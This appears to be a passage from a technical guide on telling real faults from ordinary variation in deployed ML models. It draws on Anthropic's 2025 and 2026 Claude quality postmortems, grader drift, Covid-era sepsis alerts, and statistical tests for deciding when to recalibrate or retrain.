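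The ranking can't show whether a suspicious input changed because of a fault or because of users. It always lists 30 candidates, even if nothing is broken, and the paper doesn't report how the ranking performs after a purely natural shift. Engineers still have to trace each candidate back to its source.

### When the measurement is wrong

An error rate can also rise because the system records outcomes incorrectly. Y* is the recorded version of the true outcome Y, just as X* is the recorded version of X. Leest and colleagues leave faults in Y* to future work, so their method wouldn't detect them.

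Suppose the music service loses 5% of its renewal records, and every user without a record counts as having churned. In the original example, 895 of every 1,000 users renew, so the recorded churn rate rises from 10.5% to 15.0%. The model's measured accuracy falls from 91.5% to 87.4%, although its predictions are as good as before. A manager could easily conclude that customers are leaving for a competitor. The service can check by comparing the number of recorded renewals with the payments that reached its bank account.

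Logging faults can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 10% of a chat assistant's conversations are long and fail 20% of the time, while the others fail 5% of the time. The true failure rate is 6.5%. If the logging program crashes on long conversations and loses them, the dashboard shows 5%. Engineers can find this fault by comparing the number of conversations at the server with the number in the log.

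Language models add another source of error, because operators often use a second model to grade the answers. If the assistant answers a share a of questions correctly, and the grader is wrong about a random share e of answers, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If an assistant's true accuracy is 90% and its grader is wrong 5% of the time, measured accuracy is 86%. If an update to the grader raises its error rate to 10%, measured accuracy falls to 82%, although the assistant has not changed. Operators can test for this by having the current grader re-mark a stored set of old answers. If the marks are lower than before, the grader has changed. People should also mark some of these answers by hand, because the new grader may be more accurate than the old one.

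A sound model may become unreliable if it learns from the faulty records. Vishnampet and colleagues describe how this happens in advertising, where models train continuously on users' clicks. A corrupted input makes the model overestimate how likely people are to click on an advertisement, so the system shows it more often and fewer people click than predicted. Those results then enter the training data. By the time engineers investigate, the inputs, the outcomes and the relationship between them may all have shifted. The fault inside the system has caused a real drop in how often users click on the advertisements they see.

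## When have real faults passed for ordinary variation?

In 2025 and again in 2026, internal problems made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers for weeks. Users complained early both times, but the company at first had trouble telling their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It later published a detailed report on each incident, so outsiders can see which problems the company's checks caught and missed.

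### August and September 2025: three serving faults

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It serves customers directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Its report *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping serving faults.

The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic had set up servers for a coming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could read a million tokens at once, and a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to them. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers sent many more short requests to them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The report doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

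Routing was "sticky", so if one message went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages probably did too. Some users therefore had whole conversations go badly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one misrouted message. A low error rate can affect that many people if they use the tool often. For example, if 0.8% of sessions start on the wrong server, someone who starts 45 sessions has about a 30% chance of at least one bad session. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

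The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. In Anthropic's example, a Thai greeting appeared in the middle of an English answer. Some code also contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third was a fault in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. It had a longer history.

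### The workaround that hid a fault

Claude picks each token at random from the most likely candidates, usually those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when random selection was turned off, and they added a workaround.

They later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers, so two steps could rank different tokens as most probable. In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4012, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one step records the highest probability as 0.4012, and the next keeps only tokens whose rounded probability is at least that high, it discards the most probable token.

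On 26 August 2025, Anthropic released new code that fixed this mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper defect. The servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

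The fault was hard to catch because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work one time and fail the next. Engineers eventually isolated the fault in a short program that gave the right result on an ordinary processor and the wrong one on a TPU. They switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

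### Why the evaluations missed it

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and gave the change to a small group of users first, but none of this caught the damage. The company mainly explained that its evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model can write one wrong line and still finish with working code, so a benchmark that scores only the final result may show no change.

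The routing fault may also have passed for ordinary variation because its effect was small. The report gives the share of requests that were misrouted but not how many of their answers were worse. If one in ten misrouted requests failed because of the error, the overall failure rate would have risen by only 0.08 percentage points in early August and 1.6 points in the worst hour.

The company gives other reasons for the delay. It relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which protected users but made faults harder to reproduce. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, because the change looked routine and the company had no clear way to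 match complaints to recent changes.

| Check | What it showed | What it could not see | Did it separate fault from variation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and safety evaluations | No drop that matched the complaints | Isolated mistakes from which Claude recovered | No |
| Engineers' trials and small first releases | Nothing that stopped the releases | Probably faults that needed a particular server or batch size (an inference) | No |
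| User reports in early August | Some complaints of worse answers | Which server or software had produced an answer | No, they looked like normal variation |
| User reports in late August | More frequent and persistent complaints | The cause, because three faults produced different symptoms | Yes, they led to the investigation |
| A short test program on two kinds of processor | Wrong results on TPUs only | How often the fault had affected customers | Yes, for the compiler fault |

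The test program's results did not settle every case. Engineers could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but they withdrew the new code from that model too as a precaution.

### One explanation after another

Anthropic disclosed the causes in stages. In its first notice, in late August, it blamed a software rollout for 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 and said that Opus 4 had the same problem. The dates and models suggest that this was the TPU fault. Willison (2025) found the notice remarkable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. The notice did not mention the routing error, which had by then been active for more than three weeks.

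On 9 September, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), described two more faults and still listed Opus 4.1 as under observation. Three days later, the company added Opus 3 to the affected models. The full report followed on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Someone who had accepted the August notice as a complete explanation would have repeated the single-cause fallacy, this time by attributing the whole change to one fault instead of to a season.

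Users objected to both the delay and the lack of detail. A blog post from early September, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), accused the company of staying silent until public pressure forced a response. It described Opus 4.1 losing track of a long document and suggested a possible link with new usage limits that took effect on 28 August. It also demanded change logs, rollout times and routing percentages. The full report gave many of these, but Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, still called it the minimum level of transparency.

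InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter who noticed that unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, seemed to be missing, and thought the company was relying even more on evaluations instead. An engineer at Google DeepMind wondered whether the flexibility of three hardware platforms was worth the downsides for users. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologised and acknowledged capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August as well.

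Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened its models to save computing power. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That statement is about its intentions. Quality could still have varied with daily traffic, because the compiler fault depended on batch size, which usually grows with load. Anthropic published no hourly figures that would confirm or refute this.

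### March and April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

The second incident affected Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork. The problems were in the software around the model. Anthropic says the API, which other companies' programs use to access its models, was unaffected, but it doesn't describe how it checked.

| Change | Active | Models | Users affected |
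|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who kept the default setting |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction limiting answer length | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | People whose sessions used the new instructions |

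Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers. On high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. In Anthropic's tests, medium had been slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. This internal change worked as engineers intended, and the company explained it in a message inside the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. In April, Anthropic restored the high default and called the change the wrong trade-off.

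This change may not have ended for everyone on 7 April. VentureBeat reports that the public list of changes for that day included business plans, cloud services and customers who pay through the API, but not individual subscribers. Anthropic does not say in its report whether individual subscribers received the new default on the same day.

### How Claude Code lost its reasoning

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with every new message, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. A cache temporarily stores text the servers have already processed, so they don't have to process it again each time. After an hour without activity, the cached text was gone and the servers had to reprocess the conversation. Anthropic decided to reduce that work by deleting old reasoning once, when the user came back.

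Because of the bug, the program also deleted old reasoning on every later turn. Suppose a user returns after lunch and sends five more messages. As designed, Claude would lose its reasoning from the morning but keep all its reasoning from the afternoon. With the bug, it kept only the latest block each time. If the user wrote while Claude was using a tool, it even lost reasoning from the current task. Claude kept working, but it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

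The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes made the bug difficult to reproduce. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

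Anthropic describes sessions left idle for an hour as a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when the report came out and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones. Tests based on the company's idea of typical use would have missed one of the main ways this customer worked.

### A 3% drop

The third change was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality.

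During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing individual lines from the instructions. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the limit at once. The report doesn't give the number of tasks or specify whether 3% means percentage points. If the score fell from 90% to 87%, detecting the drop reliably with two independent samples would take about 1,800 tasks in each.

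The drop could also have been partly chance, since only one of several evaluations showed it. It appeared in two models, which makes chance less likely, though related models tested on the same tasks can share quirks. Waiting for certainty would have made little sense, because deleting a line of instructions takes almost no effort.

### What users and the company saw

When complaints began in early March, Anthropic started to investigate but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. The most detailed outside evidence came on 2 April from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo concluded that the model was reasoning less and had begun editing code before reading enough of it.

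Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed the main conclusion. He replied that a change in February had hidden the model's reasoning from the display, so there was less to measure even if the model thought as much as before. This is a reasonable explanation for a fall in visible reasoning, but it doesn't easily explain why Claude read fewer files before editing, because the display has no obvious effect on that.

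*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that working style in Laurenzo's data changed from late February into early March, so the shift apparently began before the first of Anthropic's three changes. Cherny had mentioned another possible cause, a feature introduced in February that lets the model decide how much to think. Posting on a discussion forum as bcherny, he described five sessions that a user had submitted. All five used high effort, so the lower default effort setting could not be the cause. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. Cherny suspected the new feature and suggested turning it off. One user reported a great improvement afterwards, but another got results as poor as before. Anthropic's report doesn't mention the feature, so it may leave out a cause of part of the decline.

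Some of the evidence against Anthropic was weak. On 12 April, an outside benchmark called BridgeBench reported that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen by 15 percentage points, and the result spread widely as proof of a decline. Paul Calcraft, an independent researcher, objected that the earlier test had used six tasks and the later one 30, VentureBeat reports. On the six tasks in both tests, the score fell by about two points, mostly because of a single answer. People took this ordinary variation for a fault during an incident in which real faults were passing as normal.

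On 26 March, the day it released the faulty deletion code, Anthropic announced that users would reach their session limits faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, because demand had grown. The bug also used up the limits faster, because deleting reasoning made the servers reprocess more text. A user who ran out early could have blamed the announced policy alone. Running out early at a weekend would have been better evidence of another cause, although Anthropic had also shortened some cache times on 6 March, which could have had the same effect.

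| Check | What it showed | What it could not see | Did it separate fault from variation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviews, automated tests and staff use | No sign of the deletion bug | Long-idle sessions, unless someone tested them (an inference) | No |
| First attempts to reproduce the complaints | No problem | The bug, which other changes suppressed in most sessions | No, confirmation took over a week |
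| Evaluations before the length limit | No loss of quality | A small loss on tasks outside the chosen set | No |
| Broader evaluations with lines removed | A 3% drop in two models | The deletion bug and the effort setting | Yes, for the length limit |
| Laurenzo's session logs | Less visible reasoning and earlier edits | Reasoning that the display had hidden | Partly, but not which change was responsible |
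| User feedback with specific examples | Failures that engineers could try to repeat | How common each failure was | Yes, Anthropic credits it with making the fixes possible |

### Reasons and criticisms

Anthropic says the delay occurred because three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Its staff often used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and its evaluations covered too little. These reasons fit the dates and the technical details.

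Users were angrier about what the company had told them in the meantime. In mid-April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described a theory that people had grown used to Claude and were noticing its flaws more. Anthropic's staff had pointed to the display change, the new settings and user preferences. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and one security executive called a month's wait for the explanation "crummy". LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a warning during an incident more than a thorough explanation weeks later.

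Anthropic's motives were also disputed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who suspected that the company deleted old reasoning to save money and used shorter waits as an excuse. Anthropic's report says the change would reduce the cost to users of resuming a session, and the company told Fortune that demand had strained its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. A shortage of computing power may have made such savings attractive, but this doesn't show that the company lowered quality on purpose.

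Anthropic's assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models has to be read narrowly, however. The lower effort setting deliberately traded some quality for speed, although the model itself stayed the same. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 silently gave some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Anthropic had disclosed this safeguard in a 319-page document, and it promised more transparency after a backlash. The safeguard was unrelated to demand, but a customer who saw only the answers could easily have mistaken its effects for chance variation or a fault.

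Some users doubted that the April fixes were complete. After the report, one told the company that Claude Code had been barely usable for the past couple of days, although all three changes had ended by 20 April. Another said the length limit was still in the instructions. These complaints could reflect an outdated installation, ordinary mistakes or a further fault, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

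### Why overlapping faults are hard to find

Both incidents involved several small problems that began on different dates and reached different groups of users. This made it less effective to search for the cause in the usual ways, by looking for a single starting date or a single affected model or platform.

When several faults overlap, a successful repair can also look useless. Suppose a service normally gets about 100 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 15, and three faults each add 15, raising the total to 145. Repairing one fault lowers it to 130, a fall no larger than an ordinary daily fluctuation. The engineers may conclude that they repaired the wrong thing, or put the faulty code back.

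Investigators would do better to test each suspected change on the users it could have affected. The deletion bug should make resumed sessions worse than uninterrupted ones, even for people who had chosen high effort. The length limit should harm both kinds of session equally. Each comparison can detect its fault while the others are still active, if the users and their work are similar.

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the live servers. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. These measures suited faults in serving the model, but they probably would not have caught the 2026 problems, because those arose in Claude Code before a request reached the servers.

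The 2026 remedies covered more of this path. Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public version, to run broad evaluations for each model after every change to its instructions, and to release risky changes gradually, with a waiting period. It also planned to improve its automated code review. Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug when engineers gave it the faulty code and all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Finding a known bug is an easier test than searching new code, because nobody has to count the false alarms.

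### How often do benign explanations fail?

Like Google's outage counts, these reports cover only known faults, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary variation is the right explanation. Suppose 100 services each see a wave of complaints, and ordinary variation causes 90 of the waves while faults cause ten. If three of the ten companies with faults publish a report, every published case will involve a fault, even though ordinary variation was the right explanation 90% of the time.

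Published reports could also leave out many failures, because some companies never find the fault and others repair it without telling anyone. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail. Its faults also affected enough vocal customers to get noticed, whereas a bank whose fraud model wrongly blocks a few hundred honest shoppers may never get many complaints. A company that publishes two careful reports may therefore look less reliable than a competitor that publishes none.

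To estimate how often it dismisses real faults, an operator would have to record every shift it attributed to ordinary variation or outside causes, thoroughly investigate a random sample, and count the faults.

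## If the cause is external, is the change harmless?

If the bank finds no fault and confirms that Christmas shopping caused all of its 31% rise, it still needs separate evidence about harm. An external cause doesn't show that the model works as well as it did in October.

### Three effects of a population change

Suppose the model is wrong about 3% of large online purchases and 0.5% of all other payments. With October's mix of payments, its error rate is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or 0.75%.

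A population change can leave this rate unchanged. If customers move some of their shopping from weekdays to Saturdays, and the model is equally accurate on both, its performance stays the same even though its inputs have shifted.

The change can also bring harder cases. If large online purchases grow to 17.75% of payments, the error rate rises to 0.94%, even though the model is as accurate as before on each kind of payment. Retraining may not help much, because large purchases may be harder to judge.

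Finally, the relationship the model learned may stop holding. In December, honest people buy expensive things from unfamiliar shops and send them to other people's addresses, which was a sign of theft in October. If this raises the error rate among large online purchases to 4%, the overall error rate becomes 1.12%.

Large shifts in inputs can be harmless. NannyML, a monitoring company, trained a model to predict electricity use in the Moroccan city of Tetouan. In December, the model's two most influential inputs, temperature and humidity, set off drift alarms because winter had come, but the model's errors stayed within their usual range. NannyML sells an alternative to drift alarms, and its December result rests on only about four readings.

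In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) also found that inputs can shift without consistently hurting performance. Between the first and second halves of a set of 590,000 online card transactions, 190 of 428 inputs shifted at p < 0.001, but a fraud model's performance did not consistently fall. Some of those shifts may have been tiny, since even small differences can be statistically significant with so many transactions.

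### A test that ignores harmless shifts

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents a test that raises an alarm only if a model gets worse by more than a chosen amount. The test tracks the model's *risk*, or average loss. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, the risk is the error rate.

1. Estimate the risk in the reference window from cases with known outcomes, and add a margin for sampling error. If the model was wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the margin is 2.5 percentage points, the upper bound is 12.5%.
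2. Choose the largest acceptable increase, for example 5 points. The alarm line is then 17.5%.
3. Whenever new outcomes arrive, calculate the average risk since monitoring began and subtract a margin to get a lower bound. The bound is anytime-valid, and the margin shrinks as outcomes accumulate.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the alarm line.

If the true risk never exceeds the reference risk by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities (for example, 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%). This holds for any kind of shift, as long as the cases are independent and the loss has a maximum.

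The test can miss an unacceptable error rate. In the example, a true error rate of 16% is above the acceptable 15% but would probably never set off the alarm, because the alarm threshold is 17.5%. A larger reference sample would lower that threshold.

The second blind spot matters more for seasonal changes. If the model is wrong 10% of the time from January to November and 25% of the time in December, its average error rate for the year is only about 11%. The bank could start a fresh test on Black Friday. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This method gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms. It guarantees only that the average wait before a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is each test's error probability. With daily steps and δ = 5%, the average wait could be as short as 20 days.

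In their experiments, many visible changes were harmless. They trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, gave it distorted ones and tolerated a 10-point rise in its error rate. Only moving the digit within the picture was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person. In another experiment, a classifier returned a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the researchers tolerated a 5-point rise in how often the set missed the right label. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog in the photographs was consistently harmful.

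### Outcomes are still necessary

The test still works when outcomes arrive late, but the alarm is then late too. The bank could shorten the wait by phoning a random sample of customers with flagged payments and asking whether they made the purchase. That would measure how often flags are wrong, but not how much fraud is missed.

Label-free monitors don't need outcomes. They typically train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) traces this approach to work from 2024. But the second model is also trained on old data, so it can miss a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

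A compromise is to combine many automated judgements with a few more reliable ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test in this way. Suppose a language model grades 10,000 of a chat assistant's answers and marks 8% as wrong. People check another 200 answers and find 12% wrong, while the grader marks only 9% of them as wrong. The grader's figure is 3 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%. The limit on false alarms holds even with a poor grader, but the estimate is less precise.

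Operators can call a shift harmless only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the current error rate is below the acceptable limit. If the model is wrong in 12 of 100 recent cases, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 20%. With a limit of 15%, they need more outcomes before they can decide.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, let a model keep working unsupervised only if this upper bound is within a set limit. With a limit of 20%, their formula requires at least 180 checked predictions, even if the model got every one right.

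### Sepsis alerts during Covid

A real external change led one hospital to switch off its model. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic, alerts staff to hospital patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid patient, because nurses reported that there were too many alerts.

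*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The table shows daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined in selected weeks.

| Time relative to the first Covid case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
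| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share of patients with alerts to cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients. Cancelled surgery alone can't explain the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the earlier 953 alerts a day among the later 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day need another explanation, such as the arrival of Covid patients.

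It is less clear whether the extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call Michigan's alerts spurious and write that the pandemic fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that switched the model off, so they knew the case well, but their letter gives no accuracy figures, and Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy either. More than a quarter of patients admitted to hospital with Covid in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have correctly flagged a patient in danger.

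The alerts could do harm even if they were accurate. Wong and colleagues point out that alerts can disrupt care when staff and beds are scarce, and that hospitals' routines for sepsis mostly assume a bacterial infection. A hospital that monitored only the model's error rate could have missed this harm, so operators have to decide whether they are protecting accuracy, workload or both before they choose a tolerance.

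Alert burden remains a problem for this product. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but performance varied widely between institutions and many alerts were false.

### A stable average can hide a harmed group

An overall error rate can stay the same while the model gets worse for one group. Suppose the rate is 1% for everyone in October. In November, it rises to 5% for the 5% of customers who have just moved to the country and falls to 0.79% for everyone else, so the overall rate is still 1%.

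Singh and colleagues look for such groups in two stages. First, they test whether any sufficiently large group has lost more accuracy than the tolerance allows, either because its mix of cases changed or because the relationship between inputs and outcomes did. They use one part of the data to find the group that seems worst affected and the rest to test it, because the worst of many groups will look bad by chance. Second, if they find a harmed group, they test whether a change in a few inputs is enough to explain the loss.

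They applied the method to a model that predicts who has public health insurance. The model learned from Nebraska census data, and its accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana. In a group that made up about half of Louisiana's data, accuracy was 19.4 points lower.

They then compared two repairs using AUC, which is 50 for random guessing on their scale. Retraining the model for everyone raised the overall AUC from 69.2 to 73.0, but left another group at 41.8. Updating it only for the harmed group, and only for the demographic inputs that seemed responsible, gave 74.8 overall and 66.4 for that other group. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the evidence that general retraining can leave a group behind is stronger than the evidence that the targeted repair is better.

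Their second case shows why a convincing explanation based on population change should not end the search for faults. A model that predicts hospital readmissions was 6.1 points less accurate at a safety-net hospital, which treats many poorer patients, than at the academic hospital where it was trained. In one group, the loss was 15.4 points. The hospitals' different populations could easily have explained the loss. But the test pointed to the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals' data counted these visits differently. After they corrected this, the difference in the mix of patients no longer caused a significant loss in any group.

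Both examples compare places, but the same method can also compare periods, such as October and November. A negative result is weak evidence that nothing changed. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each source, the test found a real change in a harmed group only 56% of the time.

### When the change comes back every season

Operators may assume that a model can cope with a known, recurring pattern. Brom (2026) tested this assumption in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, using a language model that decides which of five things a user wants. The system acts on confident answers and sends the rest to a person. It should be right in at least 95% of the cases it handles alone.

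Brom created two cycles that repeated every 2,000 requests. In one, the share of requests with typing errors rose from zero to 100% and fell again, which made the model less accurate. In the other, users switched from Portuguese to English and back, which made almost no difference to its accuracy. The table shows how often the system fell below 95% in windows of 500 requests. It also gives the average cost per request, where a wrong automatic decision costs 10, a human review costs 1 and retraining is free.

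| Response | Typing errors: windows below 95% | Cost | Languages: windows below 95% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | 51% | 0.61 | 0% | 0.41 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 44% | 0.58 | 22% | 0.46 |
| Predict accuracy from the known cycle | 32% | 0.72 | 0% | 0.48 |
| Choose the confidence threshold again in every window | 1% | 0.49 | 0% | 0.42 |

So a perfectly regular external cycle can do serious harm, and knowing its period helped less than checking recent outcomes. The best response also required people to supply the right answer for about a third of the requests during the typing-error cycle. These comparisons were exploratory and used one small model.

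Retraining made results worse during the harmless language cycle. With scheduled retraining, 22% of the windows fell below 95%, while recalibration kept every window above it. In a separate test with a single switch from Portuguese to English, 3% of the later windows fell below 95% when Brom left the model alone, compared with 26% when the model was retrained on a schedule. Every retraining creates a new model with a new threshold, and either may be worse than the old one.

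Dasari's experiments suggest another reason retraining can be an overreaction. In simulated data, the rule connecting inputs to outcomes either changed once or switched back and forth every 1,000 cases. The models did not learn between retrainings and could be retrained only a limited number of times.

| Policy | Accuracy after a single abrupt change | Accuracy with repeated switching |
|---|---|---|
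| Never retrain | 48.9% | 52.5% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 70.3% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when recent errors exceed a threshold | 61.8% | 60.1% |

Scheduled retraining added 21 points after a single change but fewer than 4 when the rule kept switching. A model retrained on the current rule may be deployed just as the old rule returns. In the slowest setting, retraining and deployment took 520 cases, more than half of each phase. When the rule kept switching, the threshold policy did better than the schedule, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Noise also triggered about two thirds to three quarters of the threshold policy's retrainings before anything had changed.

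### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | Outcomes show that performance is within the tolerance | A small group may still lose out |
| Recalibrate | The model ranks cases correctly but its probabilities are too high or too low | The ranking may be wrong too |
| Use a seasonal threshold | The season changes the workload or the cost of errors | More fraud may get through |
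| Retrain | The relationship has changed and will stay that way | The season may end before the new model is ready |
| Suspend the model | It does more harm than good and staff have a fallback | Nobody catches what the model would have caught |

Recalibration changes a model's probabilities without changing their order. Suppose one in ten payments with a score of 10% is fraud, so the odds are 1 to 9. If honest purchases of this kind double in December and fraud stays the same, the odds become 1 to 18 and the probability falls to 5.3%. The bank can replace 10% with 5.3% and keep the model. Recalibration would not be enough if a sign that used to separate fraud from honest shopping stopped doing so, as Finlayson and colleagues describe for fever and sepsis.

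A seasonal threshold is easy to set but can let more fraud through. If the bank's staff can review only 1.00% of payments, it could raise the threshold until the flagged share falls from 1.31% to 1.00%. Then, out of every million payments, 3,100 that the bank would have flagged go through without review. That is reasonable only if few of them are fraudulent, which the bank should check by reviewing a random sample of them.

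Finlayson and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining it if necessary. For seasonal illnesses, they suggest retraining the model to account for the season or using different models at different times of year. A bank with a separate Christmas model would not have to retrain its main model each November and again each January, but it would have only a few weeks of data a year to train the Christmas model on. Finlayson and colleagues also list temporarily deactivating the model as an option after unexpected events such as a new disease.

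The cost of responding to a change matters too. Lamaakal and colleagues assign retraining a cost of 12 units, returning to an earlier version 1.5 and recalibration 0.2. They compared methods on tissue images from a series of hospitals, and included a return to an earlier hospital so that overreacting would have consequences. Scheduled retraining cost 41.5 units in total and left the error rate above the 20% limit at nine time steps. Their method, which chose a response according to the measured risk, cost 24.6 units and kept the error rate within the limit throughout. The costs are invented, however, and a different cost for retraining could change the comparison.

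### When to reopen the case

A shift that is harmless at first may become harmful later. Two weeks after the first Covid case, 15% of patients in the hospitals Wong and colleagues studied had an alert. The fall in patient numbers could explain almost all of the rise in that percentage, because the earlier 953 alerts would have been 14% of the remaining 6,861 patients. A team that stopped investigating then would have been wrong within a week, when alerts rose from 1,042 to 1,363 a day.

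The bank should therefore record, together with its verdict, what would make it look again. It could reopen the case if any of these things happens:

- The flagged share is still above 1.1% on 15 January, when the holiday should no longer affect it.
- Disputes that arrive by the end of February put November's error rate above the tolerance.
- Wrongly blocked payments double in any group with at least 5% of customers.
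- An engineer finds an internal change from November that nobody had considered.

Each condition needs a person who checks it.

The bank should also keep comparing new results with the original reference window. Suppose it accepts a 0.2 percentage point increase in the error rate every Christmas and then uses the new rate as its reference. In five years, the rate could rise from 0.75% to 1.75% without any yearly increase exceeding the tolerance.
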